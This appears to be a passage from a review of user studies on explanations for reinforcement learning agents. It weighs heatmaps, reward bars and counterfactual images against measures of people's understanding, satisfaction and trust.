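In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations of past decisions help people predict later ones. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. The 124 participants had never studied AI. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and, depending on their group, an explanation.

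One group saw heatmaps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. The reward bars split each action's Q-value into six parts, such as the expected reward for damaging an enemy fort. The heatmaps showed how much a bar changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by changing it from a friend to an enemy.

Whether people predicted correctly depended far more on the situation than on the explanation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. At some others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. No group improved over time. At three decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. Some of the people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and reached a wrong answer. People with no explanation used a simple rule, such as attacking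 the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, while the other three groups together ran out 10 times.

Participants also described the agent's method at the end. People who had seen both heatmaps and reward bars gave better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen reward bars, with or without heatmaps, did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heatmaps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

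Participants' descriptions also favour the bars. The agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen heatmaps. About half of all participants saw heatmaps, so even if heatmaps had no effect, ten or more of the fifteen would have seen them about 15% of the time.

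Anderson and colleagues may have encouraged a misreading by telling participants that the heatmaps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". But the network received the whole game map at once, and the colours measured how its predictions changed when objects changed. Comparing heatmaps to a person's gaze invites the same mistake people made in the Pacman pilots, which was to infer that an agent is thorough because its highlights range widely.

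Heatmaps seem to help a little more with image classifiers. Huber and colleagues cite two studies in which people who saw heatmaps predicted a classifier's decisions better than people who didn't, though they were still right only about 60% of the time. Huber and colleagues add in a shorter version of their paper that a heatmap of an agent is harder to interpret, because the viewer must also work out how the highlighted areas affect a long series of actions.

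### Heatmaps as hints for chess players

Puri and colleagues found larger effects, but they measured something else. They asked 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 to solve 15 puzzles. Some puzzles came with a heatmap explaining the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program, and the rest had no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
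| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues describe the maps made by Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but their table shows that players solved less than half as many puzzles with these maps as with no map. A heatmap that draws attention to the wrong pieces can therefore make players much worse at solving puzzles. Puri and colleagues also observed that the maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

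However, the players were trying to find a good move, not to understand Stockfish. A heatmap that marked the pieces involved in the winning tactic revealed part of the solution. The results show that SARFA produces useful hints, but not that it faithfully describes the program's computation.

### Showing what would change the action

A heatmap can show that a ghost matters without showing whether it attracts or repels the agent. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tried counterfactual images in *GANterfactual-RL*, which are frames altered with the aim of making the agent choose a different action. In one example, a Pacman agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pellet. In the altered frame, a ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

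To make such images, the researchers sorted frames by the action the agent chose. They then trained a network to turn a frame from one group, such as "left", into a frame from another, such as "right", while changing as little as possible.

Their user study again had three Pacman agents with different rewards. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People without counterfactual images averaged 0.8 out of 3 points, those who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's advantage over no counterfactual images was significant (p = 0.001), whereas relevance maps had given no significant advantage over important moments alone.

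Part of this difference may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per group and kept all 30 in the group without images but only 23 in the group with the new images. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the images, which couldn't apply to the group without any. Removing inattentive people from only one group would make the images look more helpful than they were.

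The images were also often wrong. In computational tests on the Pacman agents, the new method's images produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older method's 20% to 28%. Even so, people who saw the older method's images scored higher on average than people who saw none. An explanation can improve scores on a test of understanding even if it is often wrong about the agent, so user studies can't replace tests of faithfulness.

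Better understanding did not help people choose between agents. Participants said which agent they would pick to score more points and which to survive longer, and neither kind of image made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that this choice also requires knowing the game well. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can earn very high rewards by eating blue ghosts, though people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

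### Satisfaction and understanding

People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how much they have learned from it. In the counterfactual study, people who saw the older images scored higher than people who saw none, but were less satisfied (3.20 versus 3.77 out of 5). The researchers predicted that the new images would raise satisfaction, but people who saw them were also less satisfied than people who saw none (p = 0.996 in a one-sided test of the prediction). Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

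In the study of relevance maps, satisfaction and understanding were both higher when people saw important moments rather than likely ones. In the task about the agents' strategies, satisfaction ratings without maps were 3.63 for important moments and 3.17 for likely ones (p = 0.021). Adding maps didn't raise satisfaction in either task.

Some recent papers still use ratings as evidence of understanding. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with graphs of cause and effect, asked people whether the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing. It reports high average agreement, but people who were confident in a false belief about the agent would also agree. *ReShap* (2026) instead asks people to work out the agent's next action from a simplified policy, which can be marked right or wrong, and measures trust separately. Similarly, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents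 Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that measures whether they can find the cause of an agent's failure separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

The designs of these two studies would also suit research on heatmaps, although neither study is about them. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) produces heatmaps of agents but includes no human evaluation, and leaves the comparison with human judgement to planned studies.

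### Trust in agents that don't deserve it

More trust in an agent is an improvement only if the agent is reliable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps of image classifiers and asked how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high average rating can't show by itself that people trusted the classifier appropriately, because they may also have agreed when the classification was wrong.

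Experiments in which people chose between agents are a better measure of misplaced trust in policies, and they have not found that heatmaps cause it. In the Pacman study, people with relevance maps chose the better agent at least as often as people without them. In the Breakout study, fewer people preferred the hint-pixel agent after seeing its heatmaps. But neither study showed people a reassuring heatmap of an agent with a hidden flaw, the case in which misplaced trust seems most likely.

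Much of the concern that heatmaps mislead people comes from work on image classifiers. For example, someone who sees a guided backpropagation map of a classifier with random weights could easily think the classifier had learned something sensible. A heatmap might mislead people about a policy in the same way, but this example doesn't show how often people are misled or whether they then rely on the policy more.

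Two studies without heatmaps suggest that people judge agents better when they see well-chosen examples of the agents' behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent in a simple grid world over five rounds. After each round, the agent switched to another policy, which could be better or worse, and most groups then saw a demonstration of the old and new policies side by side. Participants tended to assume their feedback had helped. They were better at spotting harmful updates when the demonstration used a layout chosen to make the two policies' scores differ as much as possible.

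Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked 270 people which of two agents was safer. Some saw estimates of reward and risk at individual moments, while others saw a graph summarising the whole policy. For one safety method, 40% of people with the estimates chose correctly, compared with 83% of people with the graph. For the other two methods, people did about equally well with either explanation (93% against 90%, and 77% against 80%).

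None of the experiments described here used attention heatmaps, so applying their results to attention heatmaps is an extrapolation. However, the word "attention" may make viewers even more likely to think the colours show where the agent is looking.

The Pong agents that follow their opponent could be used to test directly whether heatmaps cause misplaced trust. One group would watch such an agent play with heatmaps that highlight the ball and both paddles, while another group watched the same games without heatmaps. Both groups would then bet on whether the agent could still win with the opponent's paddle hidden. The agent's play is known to collapse in that case, so if heatmaps cause misplaced trust, the group that saw them would place more or larger bets on the agent.
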